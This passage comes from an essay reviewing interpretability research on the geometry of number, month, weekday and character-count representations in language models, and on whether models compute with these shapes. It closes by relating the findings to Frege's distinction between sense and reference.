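| Each number redrawn at random by its frequency | Everything about numbers except frequency | Chance |

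The spikes were nearly identical in every version, including the last. Token frequency alone can therefore produce them, but it doesn't make the last digit readable.

The ordinary text around a number contains some of the missing information, since the network reached 45.0% without ever seeing two numbers together. Ordinal endings are one possible source, because "st" follows 21, 31 and 41, while "nd" follows 22, 32 and 42. Sequences of numbers also contain information. The swapped runs came from real documents and kept their original order, and the network reached 28.8% even though the surrounding words no longer matched.

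Simple word embeddings extract less from the same text. Word2vec reached a kappa of 29.3% for last digits, and vectors built from PMI reached 27.1%. The co-occurrence counts that put the months in a circle therefore contain some information about digits, but a transformer given only one number at a time learns more.

Readability also varied with the divisor. The transformer trained on the original text scored 96.1% for division by 2, 63.5% for 5 and 34.9% for 4, but close to chance for 3, 7 and 9. Remainders after division by 5 were harder to read than last digits, even though the last digit determines the remainder. This is likely because each remainder corresponds to two last digits, such as 2 and 7, and a linear probe has trouble grouping them if they lie in different parts of the space.

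Larger models make the frequency explanation harder to sustain. The researchers tested eight pretrained models and could read last digits almost perfectly in all of them. For remainders after division by 7, accuracy was near chance in seven models but reached 84.4% in DeepSeek-V3. If multiples of 7 are no more frequent than other numbers, as the counts by Pajot and colleagues suggest, DeepSeek-V3's embeddings must have acquired this structure from something other than frequency, perhaps from arithmetic in the training text.

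Periodic structure is also only part of the geometry of numbers. A spike at period 10 doesn't show whether a model's vector for 40 is closer to its vector for 50 than to its vector for 900. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) compared the internal vectors of pairs of numbers. The logarithm of a number's size accounted for 55–63% of the variation in how much the vectors differed, and the number of digits for 8–15%. Frequency might contribute to this too, because the logarithm of a number's frequency falls almost linearly with the logarithm of its size.

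### What the network has to allow

The transformer learned readable digits from text on which the LSTM failed, so network design matters. Reducing the LSTM from twelve layers to four made no difference, but adding residual connections did.

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. With these connections, the LSTM reached a kappa of 85% for division by 2 and 39% for last digits. The variation within remainder classes also became much less lopsided, with the ratio between its widest and narrowest directions falling from 8,569 to 1,048. The result for last digits was still well below the transformer's, so residual connections explain only part of the difference.

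The optimizer, the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training, had a smaller effect. AdamW and a newer rule called Muon produced the same spikes but different kappas for last digits. Switching from AdamW to Muon raised kappa from 72.1% to 85.4% in the transformer and from 69.7% to 77.8% in Gated DeltaNet, but lowered it from 80.1% to 76.7% in Mamba-2, a third design.

Readable digits may also help a model learn arithmetic. When both transformers were further trained on sums of six-digit and nine-digit numbers, the one first trained on ordinary text learned faster than the one first trained on randomly redrawn numbers. However, redrawing the numbers would also have prevented the second model from learning anything else about quantities from text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the geometry.

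In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue that the training objective itself favours linear structure. In their mathematical model, the next word is a combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as male or female, and the context settles some of them. When the context settles that the next word is male, the model should give "queen" almost no probability compared with "king". Training keeps increasing the gap between the two words' scores. Jiang and colleagues prove that, if the context vectors stay fixed, this turns the offsets between all word pairs that differ only in gender toward the same direction.

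They describe the result as independent of architecture. But their theory assigns each context its own vector, without a network that has to compute it from the words, so it leaves out the part of the system that differs between an LSTM and a transformer. The theory may explain why a concept takes a linear form once a network can distinguish the relevant contexts, but it can't be used to predict whether a given network will learn to distinguish them.

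### Circles that come from sums

Networks can also acquire readable digits without any English text. The researchers trained transformers from scratch only on addition problems with numbers of up to nine digits. The tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits, so the network must compute the answer group by group. In 457,812 + 268,395, the last groups, 812 and 395, add up to 1,207. The network must output 207 and carry 1 to the next group, where 457 + 268 + 1 gives 726.

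Each output token is thus a remainder after division by 1,000, so the numbers wrap around from 999 to 0. This remainder determines the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, which all divide 1,000. The networks developed spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 and remainders that could be read almost perfectly, whichever optimizer the researchers used.

When both numbers and their sum had at most three digits, no sum wrapped around. There were only about 500,000 different problems, and a network could solve or memorise them in many ways. The outcome depended on the optimizer and the random starting point. Muon produced spikes at unrelated periods. With AdamW, the network suddenly improved on new problems from one starting point but never learned to solve them from another. Remainders were nearly unreadable in all of these runs.

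Another comparison used six-digit addition with two tokenizers. The spikes and readable remainders appeared when numbers were split into groups of three digits, but not when most six-digit numbers had their own token. Tokenization therefore helps determine whether the task contains a circular problem. But the single-token version needs up to a million tokens instead of a thousand, so each token appears less often in training, which could explain part of the failure.

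*Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical reason to expect waves in such cases. It proves that, under certain conditions, a network's weights contain the Fourier transform for a finite group if the operations in that group leave the network's output unchanged. Addition on a clock face has this kind of symmetry, because increasing one number and decreasing the other by the same amount leaves the answer unchanged. The proof does not show that an ordinary transformer meets these conditions, but it explains how a task can produce waves even when word frequencies in the training data are not periodic.

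The numeral system determines which waves appear. The researchers repeated the six-digit task in base 10, base 15 and base 16. Probes perfectly recovered remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and by 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance.

They explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem. If two divisors have no common factor, an integer's remainders after division by each determine its remainder after division by their product. A network can therefore split addition in base 15 into two smaller problems, one using remainders after division by 3 and the other using remainders after division by 5. It cannot split base 16 this way, because 16 has only the prime factor 2. This fits the results, but one might have expected the network to learn at least parity in base 16, since the last digit shows whether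 a number is even and the parity of a sum depends only on the parities of the numbers added.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that models trained on ordinary language also organise numbers around the numeral system, with a separate circle for each digit. This fits their arithmetic errors, which tend to spread across the digits of the answer instead of clustering around its true value.

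### More features than dimensions

A network usually has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. Researchers call this superposition. Superposition shaped the clusters and circles in the autoencoder that Prieto and colleagues trained to compress and reconstruct lists of the words in a passage.

The autoencoder's output for "Christmas" combines a signal from that word with a contribution from every other word in the passage. Each contribution is proportional to the inner product of that other word's vector and the vector for "Christmas". Earlier work treated these contributions as noise, which a network can suppress by subtracting a constant and replacing any negative result with zero. But contributions from related words such as "December" usually improve the output, so it is useful for the network to give related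 words similar vectors.

Names connected with the Beatles show how much the reconstruction of a word can depend on the other words in the passage. The network reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames reasonably well in real passages, and its reconstructions explained over half the variation in when those words occurred. When the researchers presented one of these words alone, the network could hardly reconstruct it. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved the reconstruction.

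Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, encourages this kind of sharing. If a network gives each of 10,000 words its own signal at full strength, the sum of its squared weights is about 10,000, compared with about 200 if it compresses the words into 200 shared directions and keeps only their main correlations. The compressed network loses whatever distinguishes words with similar patterns of use.

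The trained networks behaved accordingly. With 200 dimensions, words formed clear clusters by meaning, such as sports or proper names. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but they became clear again when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Without weight decay, the circle of months also disappeared as dimensions were added. The months became nearly independent of one another, while the first ten Roman numerals still lay in order. This is probably because the months are more common in the text, and a network gains more from giving common words their own directions. Frequency can therefore affect whether a shape survives as dimensions are added, even when the shape comes from correlations.

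A word can have a sensible position in embedding space without being represented accurately. Many words that the small network reconstructed poorly were still in the right cluster, with medical terms near other medical terms and astronomical terms near other astronomical terms. The network had learned roughly which words a given word appears with, but not how to identify the word itself. Position in embedding space therefore doesn't fully describe how a model represents something.

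Prieto and colleagues also describe shapes that correlations do not explain. They trained a small network to predict the compass direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated in the data. The network still arranged the cities as a map, and a probe predicted the coordinates of cities left out of its training with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the directions in the network's representations that encode coordinates reduced its accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, while removing them reduced it to 22.4%.

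They use this contrast to distinguish between shapes inherited from correlations and shapes that a network learns in order to calculate something. The distinction is useful for explaining where a shape came from, but both causes can apply to the same shape. A model could inherit a circle from the text and then use it in a calculation.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a periodic shape that seems to come mainly from a shortage of dimensions. Given a text with fixed-width lines, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku can learn where to insert the next line break by tracking the number of characters since the last one. The researchers averaged the model's internal vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation. In the first three, the counts form a twisting curve like a helix.

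Nobody writes the running character count into the text, so the frequency of number words cannot explain the curve. The researchers suggest that the model needs nearby counts to have similar vectors and distant ones to have clearly different vectors. This would be easy with 150 dimensions, but with only six the curve has to bend back on itself. As two counts move apart, their similarity therefore falls, becomes negative and then rises again. They obtained the same pattern by simulating 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, with near neighbours attracting and all other points repelling one another. In this case, the shortage of dimensions has shaped a curve that the model uses to place line breaks.

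### Data and design

Token frequency explains the spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in number embeddings well. It does not explain why a linear probe can read last digits, why DeepSeek-V3 separates remainders after division by 7, or why an addition network trained in base 15 learns remainders after division by 3. It also does not explain the circle of months, because Karkada and colleagues derived the circle from a measure that largely removes the effect of frequency.

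For models trained on ordinary text, architecture is better seen as a condition for using the data than as a competing explanation. Readable last digits required both informative text and a network able to learn from it. The transformer failed to produce them when the researchers randomised the numbers, and the original LSTM failed even with the numbers intact.

When a network is trained without text, the task and the number of dimensions are stronger alternative explanations to word statistics. The addition networks learned from sums alone, and the city network from compass directions. But the training examples still determined the result. The periods in the addition networks came from the base in which the researchers wrote the numbers, and the map came from the true positions of the cities.

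These results complicate the claim that embeddings merely mirror text statistics. The claim nearly holds for the LSTM without residual connections, whose spectrum resembles that of the number frequencies and whose embeddings reveal little else about numbers. The transformer was trained on the same text, but its embeddings group numbers by last digit, which no single count in the text does. This structure still comes from the data, although the network had to combine several kinds of evidence to produce it.

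### Numbers and numerals

The experiment with different bases is more closely connected to Frege than the spikes are. Forty-five is "45" in base 10 and "30" in base 15. The numerals have the same referent but make different facts about it easy to see. Someone fluent in base 15 can tell from the final zero that the number is divisible by three, while a reader of "45" has to do a small calculation. For people, the two numerals therefore differ in cognitive significance.

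The networks trained in base 10 and base 15 differed similarly, in that each made it possible to read some of the remainders that a number's last digit shows in that base. Their geometry therefore reflects how numbers are written as well as their values. The network trained in base 16 is an exception, since it did not separate even from odd numbers, although the last digit shows this difference in base 16 too.

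But each network learned only one notation, so none had two ways of representing forty-five. A closer test would be to train one network on both notations, with each problem labeled by its base. If "45" and "30" then had different vectors, researchers could check whether divisibility by three was easier for the network to compute from one than from the other, and whether swapping the vectors reversed the difference.

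## Whether models compute with the geometry

A shape in a model's vectors can affect what the model infers only if later layers use it. If nothing in the network depended on the circular order of the months, the model would give the same answers with the months in any other arrangement, and the circle would have no cognitive significance for the model. According to the deflationary claim about use, later layers use none of these shapes. Researchers have tested the claim by altering a model's vectors for months, weekdays, numbers and character counts, and the results differ between shapes.

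### What each experiment can establish

A successful probe doesn't show what shape the information takes. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters since the last line break along a twisting curve. A linear probe still predicts that number almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), so its success alone could be mistaken for evidence that the counts lie along a straight line.

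Ablation removes part of a vector by setting it to zero or replacing it with an average. If the model then fails, it needed something in that part. Patching can show that changing one part is enough to change the answer. But patching a whole vector copies everything in it, so testing a shape requires copying only the part that belongs to the shape, or writing in a point calculated from a formula. Strong steering can put the network into a state that ordinary text never produces.

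Even a successful intervention on a circle doesn't by itself show that the model uses the circular arrangement. Suppose an experimenter moves a vector from January's place to April's, and the model answers as if the question had been about April. Later layers must depend on which month the vector represents. But they might respond to each of the twelve places separately, in which case twelve randomly scattered points would work just as well. To show that the model uses the arrangement, one needs evidence of a step that relies on it, such as a rotation that moves every month four places forward.

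Where in the network the experimenter looks also matters. The month's name comes in the middle of the question, but the model forms its answer at the last token, and a shape can be present at one position and absent from the other.

### Moving a month around its circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use their circular representations of weekdays and months to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They used offsets of up to seven days or twelve months, which gave 49 questions about weekdays and 144 about months.

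| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has both circles, but it did about as well as random guessing, which would get 7 and 12 right on average. Having a circle is therefore not enough for calendar arithmetic. The two larger models failed at the same kind of problem when it was written in mathematical notation, as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

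For the larger models, the researchers intervened at the token that names the day or month. They reduced the vectors at that token to five principal components and fitted a probe that placed each month at its proper angle on a circle. To change January to April, they wrote April's ideal point into the vector. They calculated this point from the angle alone, rather than copying it from a question about April. They also replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all the questions, so that it could not reveal the original month.

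In early layers, replacing only the circular part of the vector changed the models' answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector, and usually more than replacing all five principal components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day or month to the last token. When the researchers tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, the answer depended on a point's angle rather than its distance from the center.

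The probe may have found a circle only because the researchers trained it to find one, so they repeated the weekday experiment with the circle that their sparse autoencoder had found in ordinary text. They measured the effect as the difference between the model's raw scores for the original and the new answer, where a more negative number means a stronger effect. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the autoencoder's circle gave −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the trained probe. The autoencoder's circle was more robust to a change of layer. When the researchers applied both to layer 6, it gave −2.32, while the layer-8 probe had almost no effect, at 0.03.

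These results are strong evidence that later layers use a day's or month's position on the circle. Engels and colleagues go further and call the circles the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. Their interventions don't establish this, because they would succeed whether the later layers rotate the circle or just read off which day or month the position indicates.

### Six months after August

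Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, looked for the step that combines the month with the offset. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, which is closely related to a model in the earlier study, questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They also asked about weekdays and the 24-hour clock, and the offsets ran up to two full cycles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

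| Task | Offsets up to one cycle | All offsets | Answer in the same cycle | Answer past the end of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81.9 | 65.3 | 100 | 55.0 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 71.4 | 95.2 | 64.9 |
| Hours | 97.0 | 70.8 | 100 | 60.6 |

A model that added months by rotating a circle should answer "four months after November" as accurately as "four months after January", because a circle has no first month. Llama-3.1-8B got every month question right when the answer fell in the same year, but it often made mistakes when the answer fell in a later year. Larger offsets explain part of this difference, but accuracy was just 68% even when the count passed December only once.

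The researchers used distributed alignment search to find where the model does the sum. This method looks for a small set of directions in the residual stream that carry one piece of information, such as the month. It adjusts the directions until copying only that part of the state from one question to another has the predicted effect. For instance, copying the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce "December".

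At the last token, just before the feed-forward network of layer 18, the researchers could swap the month alone with 93% success and the offset alone with 98%. After that network, success at swapping the month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could swap the whole answer instead. The model therefore seems to combine the month and the offset in layer 18. The search gave similar results for weekdays, hours and plain addition, although the researchers ran it separately for each.

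They then looked for the circles and found a circle of months at the token "August" throughout the layers. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the month and the offset.

### Copying sums into months and months into sums

If layer 18 represents August as 8, its state after "six months after August" should resemble its state after "6 + 8 =". Feucht and colleagues tested this by patching states between the two kinds of prompt, in both directions.

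They copied the relevant part of the state from "6 + 8 =" into unrelated questions about months, expecting the model to answer "February". Across all such sums, the model gave the predicted month about as often as it answers ordinary questions about months correctly. The same procedure worked at least 40% of the time for weekdays and hours. They also copied the state from "six months after August" into unrelated addition problems, and the model tended to answer "14". It gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, such as 114. It never answered with a month.

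The best evidence comes from different sums that correspond to the same month. The sums 9 and 21 both correspond to September, so a position on a circle of twelve months could not distinguish them. But states from questions with these two sums led the model to output different numbers. The state in layer 18 must therefore contain the total before the model reduces it to a month.

This also suggests that the model sometimes makes mistakes because it adds correctly but then fails to convert the sum into a month. It gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but patching its state into an addition problem can reveal the correct total, 30. The patch revealed the correct sum for 63% of the month questions the model got wrong.

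The weekday results are less consistent. When the researchers patched from weekdays into addition, the numbers came out as if Monday were 5, but steering worked best when they counted from Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They suspect this is because weekdays, unlike months, have no standard numbering, and they don't claim to understand how the model numbers them.

### Twenty-eight neurons

The circles that the model uses in layer 18 represent numbers rather than months, weekdays or hours. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain addition problems to find the periods with which the model represents a sum. They found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, but not 7 or 12, the lengths of the weekday and month cycles. The same probes revealed circular patterns in the questions about months, weekdays and hours.

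On a circle with period 10, numbers with the same last digit share a position. The model can add on each circle separately, which for six months after August gives:

| Period | Position of August (8) | Position of six | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | 14 |

The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 can't distinguish a sum of 14 from a sum of 4, so they aren't enough to determine whether the answer is February or April. A longer period, such as 20, can distinguish the two sums. The short periods help distinguish the right answer from its neighbours. When the researchers switched off two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even, probability moved from the right answer to those neighbours.

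Those two neurons belong to a set of 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in layer 18, that account for most of the layer's contribution to all four tasks. The next table shows accuracy after the researchers switched off these 28 neurons, and after they switched off all the others in the layer. The calendar and clock questions use offsets of up to one cycle. The unaltered model's accuracies differ slightly from those above because they come from separate runs.

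| Task | Unaltered model | The 28 switched off | Only the 28 left on | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 0.5 |
| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 | 8.3 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 | 14.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 | 4.2 |

Each neuron multiplies two signals. In one neuron, the first signal is strong when the hour is a multiple of five, and the second is strong when the offset is one more than a multiple of five. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one signal similarly depends on the starting time and the other on the offset for the calendar and clock questions. Another neuron, with period 10, responds similarly to "seven months after June" and "seven hours after 06:00", so it treats June as 6. Together, neurons with the same period push the state toward the right position on the circle for that period.

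The researchers also tried to steer the model by writing a new sum onto the number circles. For "four months after March", they changed 7 to 6 and expected the answer to change from July to June. This worked on average, but only after they enlarged the circles to ten times their natural radius. Even then it largely failed for some questions, including "three months after January". *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the work published by the research company Goodfire, says the steering proves that the circles are "real computational objects", but acknowledges in a footnote that the enlargement leaves the story incomplete.

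That concession matters because such a strong push might change the answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. The patching results are better evidence, since they use states the model produced itself. Together with the effect of switching off the 28 neurons, they make a good case that Llama-3.1-8B answers these questions by ordinary addition. The study doesn't explain how the model turns 14 back into February, and it doesn't cover other models or questions that count backward.

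### What the two studies disagree about

The two teams' findings conflict less than they seem to, because the teams looked at different tokens and layers. Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the month's own token in early layers, while the addition takes place at the last token in layer 18. A model could identify August from its position on the circle, convert it to 8 and then add. The circle would then be part of the causal chain, so moving a month along it would change the answer, as the earlier study found.

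The disagreement is about what the circular arrangement of the months contributes. If the circle were the fundamental unit of computation, the model would add six months by rotating it 180°. Llama-3.1-8B doesn't appear to do this. It may use the circle only to identify the month, which would work with the months in any order. Feucht and colleagues didn't test Mistral 7B, so the question remains open for that model.

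The wording of the question could also matter. Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 month questions right in the earlier study, while Llama-3.1-8B got 82% right with different wording. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B in which month a pregnant woman would give birth, its accuracy fell to 19%. A model whose accuracy varies this much may not use the same method for every phrasing.

### Seven days or a continuous ring

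If a model used the ring of weekdays as a continuous scale, the points between two days should represent times between them. Engels and colleagues found signs of this in Mistral 7B. "Very early on Monday" moved the representation a little toward Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it toward Tuesday.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduces these shifts but disputes what they mean. In Llama-3.1-8B, a stated clock time moved the weekday's vector by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size.

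The team then tested whether the shifts affected the model's predictions. They gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday's vector halfway toward the next day. This changed the predicted time by little more than a minute at most. They also moved the vector the same distance in a direction that lies off the ring and separates late times from early ones, which changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day almost entirely outside the plane of the ring.

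Uncertainty between two days didn't place vectors in the gap between them either. For a sentence about a flight that leaves "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the vector stayed near the direction of one of the two days and moved closer to the centre of the ring. The team also examined about 33,000 excerpts from web pages that ended in a weekday. The surrounding text shifted all seven days together but hardly rotated them, and once the team subtracted this common shift, the vectors formed seven separate clusters.

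Wurgaft and colleagues earlier found that steering a model along a smooth curve through the seven days of the week changed its answers smoothly. Gupta and colleagues found that this happens only when the steering is close to the output. When they steered in layer 2, the model's behaviour barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet fully understand why networks are less sensitive to changes in some regions than in others, so the clicking is not conclusive. Weekdays are also discrete, and a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently. But the results fit the idea that the ring functions as seven labels in later layers. The labels lie in calendar order, presumably for the statistical reasons that Karkada and colleagues identified, and the model may not use that order when it answers a question.

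### Adding numbers by rotation

The evidence that a model uses an arrangement is better for numbers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three models on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%.

Whatever the origin of the periods in number embeddings, these models represent a number a in a form close to

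C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with one cosine and one sine for each period T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where C is a matrix fitted to the model's vectors. With one period this is an ordinary helix. The researchers call the version with four periods a generalized helix.

They propose that models add by rotation. To add 7 and 8 on the circle with period 10, where each unit is a turn of 36°, a model would combine turns of 252° and 288°. The total is 540°, or one full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. On the circle with period 100, where each unit is 3.6°, the two angles add up to 54°, the position of 15.

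To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's vector with one calculated from the helix formula for the right number. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the correct answer. They compared the helix with the model's real vector, nine principal components, and a polynomial with nine terms, as many as the helix has.

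| Task | Real vector | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix performed nearly as well as the real vector and better than the principal components, which suggests that it captures most of what the model uses. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the order of the numbers matters. Removing the helix from the residual stream also damaged addition about as much as removing the layer's entire vector. In the last three tasks, the principal components did better than the helix, so the model's vectors probably contain further structure that it uses for those tasks.

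Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced how GPT-J adds two numbers. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, carry the helices of both numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The feed-forward networks of layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later ones turn it into an answer. GPT-J's mistakes fit this account. Its wrong numerical answers were ten too low in 46% of cases and ten too high in 28%, and an error of ten leaves a number in the same place on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10.

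The circles probably make addition more reliable. The researchers fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors with an R² of 0.997 and tried to add by moving along it. For answers up to 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. A small error along the line easily gives the wrong number, but neighbouring digits on a circle with period 10 are 36° apart, so a small error there is less likely to change the digit.

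The evidence is weakest for the rotation. It could rely on the identity behind the circle of months, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation in the network. They point out that some small networks use their circles differently, and that Nikankin and colleagues explain arithmetic in language models as a collection of rules of thumb in separate neurons. The helix for the sum also fitted Llama-3.1-8B less well than the other two models.

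The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B narrow this gap because they multiply two signals, and the identity requires multiplying two waves, each of which depends on only one of the numbers. In plain addition, however, each of the neurons' signals depends on both numbers, so they don't match the identity exactly. There is good evidence that the models add with these circles, but weaker evidence that they use this particular identity to do it.

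### Counting characters to place a line break

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* gives the fullest account of a model using a curve. To place a line break, Claude 3.5 Haiku must count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

In one of the study's examples, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. Counting the space before it, the word "tin" would bring the line to 46 characters and fit, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model would start a new line.

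The researchers first removed the six dimensions that contain the curve of character counts from an early layer. The model's predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break, and hardly changed otherwise. In the aluminum example, they replaced the average vector for a count of 42 with the averages for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions, in three early layers and at the last two tokens, was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

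The later steps depend on how the counts are arranged as well as on their labels. Line widths lie on a curve similar to that of the counts, and certain attention heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other at a fixed offset. The inner product of the count and width vectors is large when the current count is a particular distance from the line width. Several heads with different offsets together give an estimate of the space left on the line. The model represents this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. If the counts lay at random points, a single rotation could not line them all up with the widths.

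The researchers also found sequences of characters that divert the attention heads involved in this mechanism and disrupt the model's estimate, an effect they compare to visual illusions. These errors would be hard to explain if the curve were just a by-product of training.

The curve a model uses can be imperfect. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares a model trained directly on line breaks with one trained to place its character counts on an ideal helix. Over a wide range of counts, the helix-trained model matched the target shape more closely, with an R² of 0.34 against 0.19. But its line breaks were off by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 4.6 for the model trained on line breaks.

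### Used, bypassed or unknown

The claim about use has to be judged shape by shape, and sometimes step by step.

| Shape | Model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Curve of character counts | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Used, including its arrangement |
| Number helix, in addition | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3.1-8B | Used, though the exact formula is uncertain |
| Circle of months, at the month's token | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Used to identify the month; use of the order unproven |
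| Circle of months, when adding the offset | Llama-3.1-8B | Bypassed |
| Spaces between weekdays on the ring | Llama-3.1-8B | No use found |
| Circles of weekdays and months | GPT-2 | Present, but use unknown |
| Sphere of the night sky | Six open models | Unknown |

The sky is listed as unknown because no study described here altered the sphere to see whether the answers changed, and because some models can give coordinates far more precisely than the sphere encodes them.

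The deflationary claim that models don't compute with the geometry is false as a general thesis. But it is right about one step in its best-known example, since Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a circle but doesn't use the circle to add. A tidy plot of a shape is therefore not enough to establish whether a model computes with it.

### One month, two encodings

When Llama-3.1-8B computes which month is six months after August, it encodes August in two ways. At the token "August", it encodes the month as a position between July and September on a circle with no starting month, and at the last token, in layer 18, it encodes it as the number 8.

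The two encodings make different things easy. December is next to January on the circle, but 12 and 1 are far apart as numbers, so adding months as numbers requires subtracting 12 when the total is too large. The model's mistakes fit the number encoding, since it is always right about months when the total is at most 12 and often wrong when it is higher. The way the model encodes August therefore affects which conclusions it can reliably draw about August. This effect resembles cognitive significance more than the circle's shape alone does.

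One objection is that the 8 stands for the number eight and not for August. The same neurons handle "6 + 8 =", and the state they produce leads to "14" in an addition problem and to "February" in a question about months. The rest of the question seems to connect the number to the calendar. On this view, the model converts the month to a number, does the sum and converts the result back to a month, without representing August in a second way.

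The example also doesn't meet Frege's test. Both encodings come from one word in one question, so the model has no chance to accept something about August under one encoding and doubt it under the other. Asking what month is six months after "the eighth month of the year" would come closer. If the model got the 8 without first placing the month on the circle, it would reach the same sum by a different route from this phrase than from "August". Researchers could then check whether it makes different mistakes with the two phrases.

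## Whether networks separate how a thing is presented from which thing it is

Llama-3.1-8B encodes August both as a position on a circle and as the number 8, but both encodings come from the single word "August", so they don't give rise to Frege's puzzle, which needs two expressions for one thing. A network with anything like senses should separate which thing an expression stands for from how the expression presents it. Several writers have proposed that language models have something like senses, and a team at Utrecht University has looked for a related separation inside three networks.

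### Proposals that vectors are senses

In a 2017 Computational Linguistics Seminar talk, Gemma Boleda argued that linguists who describe meaning with logic had adopted Frege's notion of reference but mostly neglected his notion of sense, and she proposed studying sense with vectors learned from text. In *Frege in Space* (2014), Baroni, Bernardi and Zamparelli had already combined such vectors with a different idea of Frege's, that the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. They hold that the contexts in which a word occurs are a core part of its meaning and complement its reference to an object.

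*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* makes the most detailed comparison with sense. It lists eight properties that Frege attributed to senses and finds nearly all of them in a model's vectors. For example, a sense doesn't belong to any one person, and models trained on similar text develop similar representations. A name such as "Odysseus" can have a sense even if it stands for nobody, and a model has a vector for it too. The paper treats only one property as open to dispute. Frege held that anyone who knows a language well enough grasps the senses of its expressions, but one could deny that a model knows a language. The paper concludes that models trained only on text may have sense without reference, but doesn't claim that their vectors are exactly what Frege meant.

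Even a simple code has most of these properties. Suppose a spy replaces every word with a number from a code book. Everyone who owns the book uses the same numbers, even "Odysseus" has one, and the numbers for the words determine the coded sentence, but nobody would call these numbers senses. The paper has a reply, since it holds that a vector represents something only through its relations to all the other vectors, and code numbers have no such relations. But then the proposal depends on the geometry, and the eight properties don't test whether the geometry affects what a model infers from two expressions for one thing.

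The paper also suggests that models treat all words as if they occurred in indirect speech. Frege held that in "Smith believes that Dylan is a musician", the name "Dylan" stands for its usual sense instead of the man. Belief reports could test this suggestion. Suppose a prompt includes the facts that Zimmerman is Dylan and that Smith doesn't know this. A competent reader will swap the names in "Dylan is a musician" but not in the sentence about Smith's belief. A model that treated all words as indirect speech would be expected to handle the two sentences the same way.

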